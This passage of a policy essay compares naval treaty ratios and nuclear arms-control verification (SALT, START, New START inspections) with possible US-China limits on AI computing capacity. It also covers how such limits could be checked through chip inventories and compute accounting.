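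Hughes justified these numbers by the rule that existing strength should set the ratio. This spared the conference a possibly years-long argument about what each navy needed, since Britain had an empire to protect and the United States had two coasts. But the American and Japanese experts disagreed about how to measure existing strength. The Americans counted unfinished ships in proportion to the work already done, and put Japan at about 60 per cent of American strength. The Japanese argued that a half-built ship cannot fight, so they counted only finished ships and got about 70 per cent.

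The rule did not really fit Britain either. Hughes's list would at first have left Britain with 22 ships totalling about 604,000 tons and the United States with 18 totalling about 501,000. Britain accepted eventual equality because of the ships the Americans were about to finish. Austen Chamberlain, the chancellor of the exchequer, had little doubt that the United States would outstrip Britain in a race (Maurer and Maurer, *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, 2023). The British economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921, and much of the press was attacking naval spending.

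The American offer was both generous and threatening. The United States volunteered to scrap more tonnage than it would keep, and more than any other country. Most of this tonnage was in ships that had not yet entered service, and the 15 older ships were obsolete. A month before the conference, President Harding told a friendly journalist off the record that the United States would join a naval race if the other powers refused the offer and wanted one. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* adds that he had wanted to finish the six American battlecruisers, and that a refusal would have helped him get the money from a reluctant Congress.

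### Japan's 70 per cent

Japanese planners wanted at least 70 per cent of the American fleet's tonnage. They assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be at least 1.5 times as strong as the defender. If Japan had 70 per cent, the American fleet would be only 1.43 times as strong, but at 60 per cent it would be 1.67 times as strong. The planners therefore believed that Japan might win a war at 70 per cent but would probably lose one at 60. The final treaty gave the United States 525,000 tons, so the ten-point difference came to 52,500 tons, equivalent to one and a half new battleships.

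Hughes knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept because the Cipher Bureau, a secret American codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley, was reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation. On 28 November Tokyo told the delegates to avoid a clash with the United States. They should try for 10 to 6.5 if they could not get 10 to 7, and could accept 10 to 6 as a last resort, provided the powers left their Pacific defences as they were. Hughes then had no reason to offer more than 60 per cent.

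Codebreaking probably saved the United States half a point in the ratio, or about 26,000 tons, less than one new battleship, but it does not explain why Japan would accept 60 per cent at all. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, had already concluded that Japan could not win a naval arms race. The naval budget had risen from 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of all government spending, and the economy shrank by more than 8 per cent that year. Maurer and Maurer quote Katō as saying that if Japan tried to compete with the United States, "we are simply not up to it".

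The battleship *Mutsu* caused a separate dispute. Hughes's list marked it for scrapping as an unfinished ship. The Japanese replied that it was already in service, and the public, including schoolchildren, had helped pay for it. The delegates let Japan keep *Mutsu* and scrap an older ship instead. To restore the balance, the United States finished two more battleships with 16-inch guns and Britain built two new ones, and each scrapped older ships in return. The totals rose by 5 per cent, to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. Under a fixed ratio, raising one party's limit raises the others' too, so Japan's extra 15,000 tons meant 25,000 more each for the United States and Britain.

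### The ban on new Pacific fortifications

In return for accepting 60 per cent, Katō asked the United States and Britain to limit the defences of their bases in the western Pacific. Article XIX of the treaty froze fortifications and naval bases in most of the three powers' island territories there, including Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong, Formosa and several Japanese island chains. It exempted Hawaii and the islands close to Australia and New Zealand. The British restrictions applied only east of the 110-degree meridian, so Britain could still build a base at Singapore.

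The clause was worth more to Japan than the missing ten points. Manila is nearly 5,000 nautical miles from Pearl Harbor and fewer than 2,000 from Yokohama. Suppose a fleet loses a tenth of its remaining fighting power for every thousand miles it steams from a proper base. After 5,000 miles, an American fleet of five units would have the fighting power of slightly less than three, so it would have no advantage left off the Philippines. The historian Arthur Tiedemann, quoted in Arms Control Wonk, concluded that the treaty protected the home territories of both countries and gave Japan "unchallengeable control in East Asian waters".

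Hughes gave up little that he could have used. He believed that Congress would never pay for large bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime, and The National Interest agrees. Japan accepted a lower number in return for a promise that mattered a great deal to it but required little of Britain and the United States at the time. Any government that wants a rival to accept a smaller share of AI will probably need to offer something comparable, perhaps access to the leader's best models or a promise to keep AI out of some military systems that the rival fears.

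### How the ratio was received

In Japan the ratio divided the government from much of the navy. Takahashi Korekiyo, the prime minister, told parliament that the conference would leave "a little surplus for the future". Vice Admiral Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert and no relation to the navy minister, considered 60 per cent a humiliation, and many younger officers agreed. A Japanese diplomat later compared 5:5:3 to Rolls-Royce, Rolls-Royce, Ford. After Yardley published his account of the decrypts in 1931, opponents of the treaty could also say that the Americans had cheated to get it.

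Katō Tomosaburō had the authority to make the navy accept the ratio, but he died in 1923. At the London conference of 1930, Japan again asked for 70 per cent. It won that share for destroyers but only about 60 per cent for cruisers with large guns. In 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. The strategic benefits of the settlement did not persuade the officers who then ran the navy. Some of them objected to a written statement that Japan was worth three-fifths of the United States, and other kinds of compensation do not address that objection.

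Hughes had left the French and Italian shares for later in the conference. France then asked for ten new 35,000-ton battleships, totaling 350,000 tons. Hughes bypassed the delegation and appealed to the French premier, Aristide Briand, who accepted half that tonnage on condition that the ratio did not apply to cruisers and submarines. The French were especially unhappy about ranking equal with Italy, because France had an Atlantic coast and a large empire to defend, while Italy's interests lay mostly in the Mediterranean. When France ratified the treaty in 1923, more than a year after signing it, the government declared that the ratio did not represent the relative importance of each power's maritime interests.

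Italy was satisfied with its share because it matched France's, which mattered more to the Italian delegates than the number of tons. At later conferences, Italy offered to accept almost any limit that France would also accept. The two countries' disagreement over parity is one reason neither took on the 1930 limits for smaller ships.

In 1935 Britain agreed a ratio with Germany alone. The Treaty of Versailles had banned German submarines and restricted the German navy to a few small battleships. Under the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, Germany could build up to 35 per cent of the tonnage of Britain and the Commonwealth. It could have 45 per cent in submarines, or 100 per cent if it decided it needed them. Unlike the fixed totals agreed in Washington, Germany's limit changed with the size of the British fleet, so if Britain added 100,000 tons, Germany could add 35,000.

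The 35 per cent limit was more of a target than a restraint for Germany, whose fleet was so small that it needed years of building to get there. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939 with the fleet still well short. A bargain between two parties about their relative shares can also change the position of everyone else. France, which Britain had not consulted, had good reason to be angry, because 35 per cent of Britain's 525,000 tons of capital ships is 183,750 tons, slightly more than France's total of 175,000.

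### From unequal launchers to equal ceilings

The SALT I freeze limited the United States to about 1,710 missile launchers in all and the Soviet Union to about 2,360, since either side could reach its maximum number of submarine tubes only by retiring older launchers. President Nixon's officials defended the gap by pointing to what the agreement left out. The United States had about three times as many heavy bombers as the Soviet Union, as well as aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory and two nuclear-armed allies. It was also well ahead in MIRVs and had roughly twice as many warheads.

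Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington state, did not think this was good enough. His amendment to the resolution approving SALT I asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental strategic forces than the Soviet Union's. The Senate adopted the amendment in September 1972 by 56 votes to 35. The offsets were real, but they were harder to explain than two numbers side by side, and they could disappear because the Soviet Union could develop its own MIRVs while keeping its extra launchers.

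President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok in November 1974 to equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers. Equal ceilings were possible because the two forces were already close in size. When the two sides exchanged official figures for SALT II in 1979, the Soviet Union had 2,504 launchers and bombers and the United States had 2,283. A ceiling of 2,400 would have made the Soviet Union give up 104, about 4 per cent of its force, and let the United States add 117. START I and New START also set equal ceilings for both sides.

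Treaties with equal totals could still have unequal terms. SALT II let the Soviet Union keep 308 launchers for its heaviest missiles, while the United States could not build any missile of that size. The Soviet Union gave up its demand to count American aircraft in Europe. Despite these differences, no president after 1974 had to defend a treaty that set a lower total for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

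### China's objection to three-way limits

Equal shares are much harder to agree on when one party is far behind. After New START expired in February 2026, Trump called for a new agreement that would include China. TRT World reports that Shen Jian, China's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, said that China's arsenal was "not in the same league" as the largest ones, and that it was therefore not "fair, reasonable or realistic" to expect China to join three-way talks. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) puts the Chinese arsenal at about 620 warheads, and the American and Russian ones at more than 5,000 each.

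Shen's argument is strong against a ratio, which on these figures would hold China to about an eighth of either rival's arsenal, but weaker against an equal ceiling. If each state could deploy 1,550 warheads, as under New START, China could more than double its arsenal, and the United States and Russia would not have to cut below the old limit. China may have other reasons to refuse, such as the inspections that would come with a treaty. A small arsenal depends more on secrecy, because an enemy that knew where all the weapons were might hope to destroy them.

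The equal ceiling would create a different problem for the United States, which would have 1,550 warheads against a combined 3,100 for Russia and China. Maurer and Maurer expect China to refuse real limits until its arsenal has caught up. A state that is behind but gaining has a reason to wait. Katō, by contrast, had a reason to sign because he thought Japan would fall further behind.

### The two rules applied to AI

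Suppose country A has 75 units of computing capacity, country B has 15, and the two want to agree on a cap. The numbers are hypothetical, though they resemble some estimates for the United States and China.

| Rule | A may have | B may have | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 5:1 at present levels | 75 | 15 | Nothing |
| Ratio of 5:1 with a cut of one-third | 50 | 10 | A gives up 25, B gives up 5 |
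| Equal ceiling of 20 | 20 | 20 | A gives up 55, B may add 5 |
| Equal ceiling of 75 | 75 | 75 | A gives up nothing, B may add 60 |

A ratio keeps A five times as strong as B at any total, so B has little reason to sign unless it expects to fall further behind without a treaty. An equal ceiling of 20 would require A to scrap 73 per cent of what it has, whereas SALT II required the Soviet Union to scrap 4 per cent. Any democratic government would have difficulty explaining such a cut to the companies that own the chips, and an undemocratic government probably would not want to explain it.

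The ceiling of 75 is more promising. It resembles the Vladivostok agreement, in which the negotiators put the ceiling near the larger force and let the smaller side build. A would have to stop growing and would lose its lead if B caught up. If B doubled its capacity every year, it would reach the ceiling in about two years and four months. If B could not make or buy the chips, it would have a legal right to equality that it could not use, as Italy and France did with some of their battleship tonnage. A government in B's position would therefore want to know about A's export controls before it signed.

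Hughes's offer suggests another way to make A's part easier, because much of what he gave up was still under construction. Similarly, much of the AI capacity that a cap would prevent exists only as chip orders and unfinished data centres. Cancelling those is expensive, but easier than switching off computers that customers are using.

The United States has already set one AI ratio on its own. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) describes American rules from January 2026 that limit exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China to 50 per cent of the chip's sales within the United States. Like the German share of 1935, the limit changes with what the stronger party acquires. China has not agreed to it, and has reportedly told its companies that it will approve H200 purchases only in exceptional circumstances.

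### How much AI compute each country has

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, according to the latest estimate. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, reported on 27 October 2026 that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. A Taiwanese news report on the same research, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), adds that China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number. Its share of computing power is much lower because many of its chips are slower.

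The American share is growing. According to Epoch figures published in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, the United States received 60 to 63 per cent of new capacity annually from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025, and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. If existing strength set the ratio, China would get worse terms each year that this continued.

Other measures produce quite different ratios. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter from February, cites Epoch and the Federal Reserve for shares of 75 and 15 per cent, or 5 to 1. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner rather than location. At the end of 2025, five large American companies owned more than 70 per cent of the total and Chinese companies just over 5 per cent, or about 14 to 1. If A's allotment were 70 units, B would get 14, 10 or 5, depending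 on which of these measures the negotiators used.

The differences come mainly from what counts as existing, the question that divided the experts in 1921. The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, though the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. China could claim a share based on the smuggled chips only if it admitted having them and the United States agreed to count chips obtained by breaking American export rules. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that the Chinese figures in its charts, which draw on Epoch's data on verified computing clusters, are lower bounds.

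Rented chips pose a counting problem like that of the battleship *Mutsu*. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that remote access accounted for about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, and a third of what it could use to train its most advanced models. A laboratory in Beijing might rent a chip that is in Malaysia and belongs to a Singaporean company. A treaty could count that chip towards the total of the country where it is located, the country of its owner or the country of its user. China would have the most to lose from counting by user, and the United States from counting by location if American companies moved their data centres abroad.

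### Whether China would accept second place

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026, written with Simon Goldstein) argues that China will not agree to any AI slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place. It proposes a pacing deal, in which both countries would slow the development of the most advanced AI, and says the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get one. This is a harder line than Salib and Goldstein took in April 2025, when *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib 2025) proposed that both governments back a single laboratory because a race for supremacy was misguided.

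Chinese reactions support the first half of the argument. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he also wanted tighter controls on chip exports, so that democracies would keep a lead "as large as possible". China's foreign ministry dismissed this as fearmongering. In Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, a telecoms expert, Ma Jihua, said that those who are ahead and struggling to stay there want everyone else to slow down. An expert in a state newspaper does not speak for the government, but Ma's reading of Amodei's proposal is plausible.

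China may also think time is on its side. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, notes that China's models are closing the gap and that it adds electricity capacity much faster than the United States. A slowdown would limit China just as these advantages began to matter. Epoch's figures on chips suggest the opposite. Each side can therefore find a measure on which it is gaining, which makes agreement harder than in 1921, when British and Japanese leaders both expected to lose a race.

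The Washington treaty gives Salib's remedy some support. Japan accepted an inferior share, and the prospect of an American building programme was an important reason. Maurer and Maurer conclude more generally that major breakthroughs in arms control have depended on rivals' fear of American power. But Hughes also offered the largest cut on behalf of the United States and gave Japan the fortification clause, and even then the Japanese navy turned against the settlement. A threat might get China to sign, but it would do little to keep China in the agreement after the threat had lost its force, unless the terms let China reach equality.

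The most obvious thing for Washington to restrict is the supply of chips, but the first objection is that China could retaliate. China can restrict exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for products such as missiles and drones, and it supplies many components of American data centres. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* notes that when Trump began a trade war in 2025, Chinese retaliation was effective and he backed down. Xi has little reason to expect a different result from the next threat.

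Cutting off China's access to chips through imports, smuggling and foreign rentals would still hurt it, though others doubt that chips still give the United States much power over the country. *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (Korea Times, 2026) cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80 per cent of China's market for AI servers this year, while the foreign share falls from 34 per cent to 21. But these are shares of a market that restrictions have kept small, which weakens the objection. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

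A threat works as a bargaining tool only if the other side can avoid it by agreeing. In September the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls related to national security were not negotiable in the trade talks. In November the United States tightened them. The new licensing threshold for foreign data centres with Chinese clients is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and Washington did not offer to drop the rule in return for a slowdown. If the controls stay whatever China does, they give China no reason to slow down.

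The American threat may also lack the credibility it had in 1921, when the ships were already on the slipways. Trump has repeatedly avoided confronting Xi over AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), and some of his advisers held up the November rule for months. ChinaTalk considers the rule a landmark but doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it.

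Some American critics would keep up the pressure on China and expect less from a deal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, argues for combining targeted dialogue with maximum pressure, on the grounds that China has little willingness to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, is more hopeful and argues that a slowdown requires mutual self-interest but not mutual trust. That could be enough to begin talks. But each side would also have an interest in cheating, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, thinks this rules out a deal. In the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), he contrasts AI with the nuclear agreements of the Cold War and says of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify".

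## How compliance was checked

The naval powers of 1922 had no inspectors. The nuclear agreements that Sacks contrasts with AI had much weaker checks at first than they did later. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union relied on what each could see from outside the other's territory. American inspectors first counted the warheads on a Soviet-built long-range missile in the mid-1990s.

### Attachés, budgets and declarations

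The Washington treaty gave no government the right to board another's ships or visit its yards. Each navy reported on itself. For every new capital ship, it had to tell the others the dates of government authorisation, keel-laying and completion, and give the tonnage and dimensions at keel-laying and again at completion. Each country also scrapped its own ships. It had 18 months to do this and had to make the condemned ships useless for war within the first six.

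The London treaties required more reporting. From 1930 the parties also reported details of most smaller warships within a month of laying them down and again within a month of completing them. The 1936 treaty required each government to announce its building programme every year and to describe each ship at least four months before laying the keel, so that rivals had time to respond.

The other navies could compare these declarations with their own evidence. Most major embassies had a naval attaché, an officer who collected information on the host's fleet, mostly by legal means. He attended launchings, toured yards when the host let him and read the newspapers. Parliaments debated naval budgets in public and often voted money for particular ships. A battleship took three years or more to build. Only a few yards had a suitable slipway, and even fewer factories made the heavy guns and armour,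 so a government with fifteen battleships could hardly have built a sixteenth in secret.

The same evidence was a poor guide to what each battleship weighed. Standard displacement excludes fuel, but a ship in service always carries some. If a battleship sinks one foot deeper for every 1,200 tons of load and can carry 4,000 tons of oil, it will float more than three feet deeper with full tanks than with empty ones. An attaché who can read the draught marks on the hull, but doesn't know how full the tanks are, can only place the ship's standard displacement within a range of 4,000 tons. A ship 10 per cent over the 35,000-ton limit would be only 3,500 tons too heavy, so he could miss the excess. To be sure, he would need the builder's weight records or a look at the fuel gauges, but no treaty entitled him to either, and several navies took advantage of this.

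After Japan left the naval treaties, American intelligence badly underestimated its new battleships, *Yamato* and *Musashi*, which were built behind screens. The Americans knew that Japan was building very large ships but long believed that they would carry 16-inch guns. The ships had 18-inch guns and displaced more than 60,000 tons.

### Satellites and the promise not to hide

Nuclear negotiators first tried to agree on inspections and failed. As Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (2026), an article on what arms control can teach about AI, in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven, because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover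 underground tests.

Satellites could check compliance without the other side's permission. SALT I and the ABM Treaty contain the same short provisions on verification. Each side would use its own "national technical means", a deliberately vague term for satellites, radars and listening posts. The American government did not publicly acknowledge its photographic satellites until 1978. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's technical means, which ruled out blinding or shooting down a satellite. Each also promised not to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification. Neither had to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

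The promise not to conceal made the photographs easier to interpret. A new cover over a silo would have proved nothing on its own, but the promise let the other side demand an explanation, whatever was underneath. The Soviet Union objected, for example, to the shelters that American crews put over Minuteman silos while modernising them. The two governments discussed the shelters in the Standing Consultative Commission, which the ABM Treaty had set up for such questions, and in 1977 the United States cut their size by almost half.

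In 1979, SALT II added a rule restricting the encryption of missile test data. A missile on a test flight radios back measurements such as its acceleration and fuel use, called telemetry. The other side recorded these signals from ships, aircraft and listening posts, and analysts could use them to estimate how much weight the missile could lift and how many warheads it released. Encryption would prevent this, so SALT II banned it wherever it impeded verification but otherwise allowed it. The rule was hard to enforce because a government that complained had to identify the signals it was missing, which revealed the ones it could normally intercept. START I replaced the rule with an almost complete ban on encryption and made each side hand over its recordings of test flights.

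SALT I, SALT II and the ABM Treaty all relied on each state's own intelligence gathering, as Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. This was enough to count silos and submarine launch tubes, but treaties that counted warheads required on-site inspections.

### Inspectors at bases and factory gates

On-site inspection began in 1988 under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of shorter-range missiles. START I, in force from 1994, extended inspection to long-range forces. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers by number, type and location, updated it every six months, and reported changes in between. Inspectors compared the list with what they found.

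The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* counts nine types of inspection under START I. The State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* names most of them, including baseline inspections, which checked the first declarations, and close-out inspections, which confirmed that a party had shut a base. Suspect-site inspections looked for secret assembly of mobile missiles. Inspectors identified a missile mainly by comparing its length and diameter with the declared figures for its type, so an American team brought five 30-metre measuring tapes and ten 3-metre ones.

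The most intrusive part of START I was continuous monitoring at missile plants, which was designed to count mobile missiles. Unlike a silo, a missile on a truck may be in a garage or under trees when a satellite passes. Such missiles are easier to count as they leave the factory, so up to 30 American inspectors lived year-round beside the assembly plant at Votkinsk, west of the Urals. Any vehicle leaving the plant that was large enough to hold a missile had to stop so that they could measure it or look inside. Russian inspectors had the same right at a rocket-motor plant in Promontory, Utah.

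The Americans left Votkinsk when START I expired in 2009. Under New START, Russia instead gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory. Each missile and heavy bomber also had a unique identifier, a permanent serial number that its owner applied and inspectors could read. If Russia reported moving a missile from a base to a repair plant, inspectors at the plant could look for its number. A missile with an unlisted number would have been evidence of cheating, so a cheat would have had to keep it away from every site inspectors might visit and hope satellites missed it.

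New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed missiles or bombers, where inspectors could check both deployed and non-deployed weapons. The other eight were Type Two, at places with only non-deployed weapons, such as storage depots and test ranges. Type Two inspectors also checked each party's claims that it had dismantled or converted weapons.

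New START also changed what inspectors could confirm. Under START I, they checked only that a missile had no more warheads than the treaty attributed to its type. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that the last START I exchange, in July 2009, credited the United States with over 5,900 warheads when the Pentagon put the number below 2,200. Under New START, the parties exchanged lists of how many warheads were actually on each missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and inspectors could choose one missile at short notice and count its warheads.

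Some critics complained that New START allowed only 18 inspections a year, down from 28 under START I. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that each Type One inspection covered as much as two START I inspections, making the 18 equivalent to 28. It added that inspectors had to cover only 35 sites, all in Russia, compared with 70 across four former Soviet republics under START I. By that count, the average site could expect 0.8 inspections a year, up from 0.4. If each visit counts only once, the figure is about 0.5, still higher than under START I.

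Between inspections, the two sides sent each other notifications. The State Department lists 43 types, covering events such as missile test flights, movements of weapons and changes to facilities. A party had to send one when, for instance, a heavy bomber spent more than 24 hours outside its home country. The two sides also exchanged complete data on their forces twice a year.

Both governments used almost all of their inspection rights. In 2011 each carried out all 18 of its inspections, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* counts 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications since February 2011. At the full 36 inspections a year, nine years would make 324. Inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed, so 328 is the final total. Notifications had averaged about six a day and continued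 until 2023.

### Counting the warheads on one missile

An American team that wanted to count the warheads on a Russian missile gave at least 32 hours' notice, without saying where it would go. It flew to one of two agreed airports, where Russian escorts examined its equipment. Within four hours of landing, the team leader named a base. The base then had one hour to comply with restrictions in the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, which prohibited taking away missiles or large closed containers, opening silo doors, or starting any work to add or remove warheads. The escorts had 24 hours to bring the team to the base.

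There the hosts declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the leader of the inspection team picked one missile. If it was in a silo, the inspectors used a satellite navigation receiver to confirm that they were at the right one. The Russians supplied the receiver, and the Americans had tested it on arrival and sealed it in its case. The inspectors then watched from no more than 50 metres away as the silo door opened, and could insist on proof that no vehicle entering or leaving the area had a warhead inside.

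The Russians usually needed to detach the missile's front section, which holds the warheads, and take it to a building. The inspectors followed, keeping the vehicle that carried it in sight. Before the Russians went in, the inspectors searched the room for spare warheads. They then watched or sealed the exits while the Russians, out of their view, removed the nose shroud and covered the re-entry vehicles. Each inspector had up to 15 minutes to look at the front section from a spot the escorts chose, no more than five metres away, and only had to count the covered re-entry vehicles and compare the total with the declared number. Afterwards the team checked the room again, and the space under the shroud, in case someone had removed a warhead and hidden it.

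Some objects on a missile's front section are not warheads. The escorts had to convince the inspectors of this, and could choose to use a neutron detector. They first measured the average background radiation at least 50 metres from the missile, then added four times its square root to set a threshold. An average background of 100 counts, for example, gave a threshold of 140. An object whose average reading was at or below the threshold counted as non-nuclear. Random variation would very rarely push a harmless object above the threshold, while a warhead containing plutonium steadily emits neutrons. Inspectors recorded any higher reading in their report, but the annex does not say that such a reading proved the object was a warhead.

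If the team found an ambiguity, the Russians photographed it with their own camera and printed copies, which both sides signed. The two governments could then take it up in the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission. Usually, the number of cones matched the list, and the team leader wrote this in the report.

Each inspection checked only one missile, but the host did not know in advance which one the inspectors would choose. Suppose a country has 400 missiles, declares one warhead on each and secretly puts a second on 40 of them. A random check has a 10 per cent chance of finding one of the 40. Ten checks in a year have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one, and thirty checks over three years have a 96 per cent chance. If the country cheats on only four missiles, the chance in the first year drops to about 10 per cent. The inspections were therefore much better at finding violations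 large enough to matter than trivial ones.

Satellites could not replace these inspections. According to NTI, after the inspections ended, the United States still detected no Russian breakout from the treaty's limits but could no longer confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit.

### What inspectors were not allowed to see

Lamberth and Scharre quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on an important obstacle to arms control, which is that the access that proves a country's compliance can also expose its weaknesses. An inspector who confirms that a base has only twenty missiles also learns how its guards work and where an attack would do the most damage. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would catch cheating and still leave the host safe. Coe and Vaynman think there is often no such level, which would explain why rivals so rarely limit their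 arms. Their cases include the great powers between the world wars and the two superpowers during the Cold War.

The New START annex shows in detail how negotiators tried to give inspectors the right amount of access. Covers hid the shape of the re-entry vehicles, from which an expert might have learned something about the warheads inside. The host country provided the camera and took the pictures. Inspectors could not use their own electronic devices at the site, and the host could impound any equipment it thought had a use other than inspection. Inspectors could read a missile's serial number, but only from a place their escorts chose.

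Each side also had reason to distrust neutron detectors built by the other. A detector might secretly record details of a warhead for the inspectors, or the host might rig it to miss a warhead. The annex therefore required whoever supplied the detectors to let the other side buy or examine a sample beforehand. The other side could also partly dismantle the detectors to be used, which then stayed in sealed containers at the airport until an inspection.

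These protections worked partly because the inspectors had little to find out. The number of warheads on a missile is a single figure, which each side had already declared, and satellites had located the silos long before. The inspections did not cover most of what would have been dangerous to reveal. Inspectors could look at a missile on a submarine in port, for instance, but no treaty obliged either navy to say where its submarines were at sea, and this secrecy protected them from a surprise attack.

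The naval powers put secrecy ahead of verification and did not let rivals inspect their ships. As a result, countries could not use the treaty to learn how thick a rival's armour was, but they also could not prove that a ship was over the treaty's weight limit.

### What Baker concluded for AI training

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) was an early attempt to apply the nuclear record to AI. It considers rules on training that needs thousands of specialised chips, with mechanisms built into the chips to help check compliance. It suggests that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties would be ones that nuclear inspectors have already managed. For example, companies and governments may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. By Baker's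 rough calculation, the direct cost of inspecting data centres would be lower than or similar to what states already accept to inspect civilian nuclear material.

The optimism depends on engineers first developing secure and affordable ways to check what a chip has done without exposing the owner's data and software. Governments would also need to set up a limited system early, with the legal powers to extend it quickly if they later wanted stricter rules. Baker observes that all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. START I, for example, extended to long-range missiles the inspections that the superpowers had first tried on shorter-range ones. That is a fair reading of the history, but moving from satellites to warhead counts took more than twenty years, and an AI agreement might not have that long.

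Baker also finds that the strongest systems for limiting arsenals, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and banning tests have had no known major failures. This record offers only limited reassurance, because there were few known attempts at serious cheating and a successful one might not be known.

International nuclear inspectors originally concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. After Iraq came close to making a nuclear weapon despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the system. An AI agreement would repeat the mistake if inspectors visited only declared data centres. It would also need a way to look for undeclared ones, or to ensure that no chips could reach them.

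### Chip inventories and records of use

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track the chips. Inspectors would first visit data centres to inventory the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. Monitors at the factories would add each new chip to the inventory as it came off the line. Inspectors at Votkinsk counted mobile missiles this way for a similar reason, because both chips and truck-mounted missiles are much easier to count at the factory than after their owners have moved them.

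Chips might later report their own location. A chip would answer signals from several servers, and its response times would limit how far it could be from each one. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometres from the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, which would identify it much as a permanent serial number identified a missile. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips probably could not protect the key well enough. Counting chips by hand needs no new technology, and they point out more generally that physical access can often make up for technology that is not ready.

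An inventory would be enough to check a limit on how much computing capacity a country owns. A limit on training runs is harder to check because a country can use the same chip for permitted work one day and a prohibited training run the next, so inspectors would also need records of what the chips did. Nuclear inspectors never had this problem because the treaties limited what each side possessed.

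In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the operator shows that the unverified time is too short for a forbidden run. For example, a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. At half the chips' peak speed, a run that reaches the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 560,000 chip-hours, or 8 per cent of that total. The operator would therefore have to prove what the chips did for 92 per cent of the month. But a developer could spread the run over a year, and the operator would then have to account for more than 99 per cent of the year's 87.6 million chip-hours.

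The inspectors could test the register by rerunning part of a declared job and comparing the results, but they would have to use computers that both sides trusted not to leak the developer's secrets. New START solved a small version of this problem by letting each side take apart the other's neutron detector, which is a much simpler piece of equipment than a data centre full of advanced chips and software. Scher and Thiergart describe mutually trusted computers as a tall order, and say most of the methods they survey need years of research before anyone could use them.

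Another suggestion is closer to the START I inspections, which used measuring tapes. Governments could require chips to sit in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and only very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could still carry a model's answers to its users, but they would make it inefficient to train a model across many groups. Inspectors would then need to check the wiring, not the software. They would also interview employees and protect whistleblowers, methods with a long record in other fields.

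### Daley's warning

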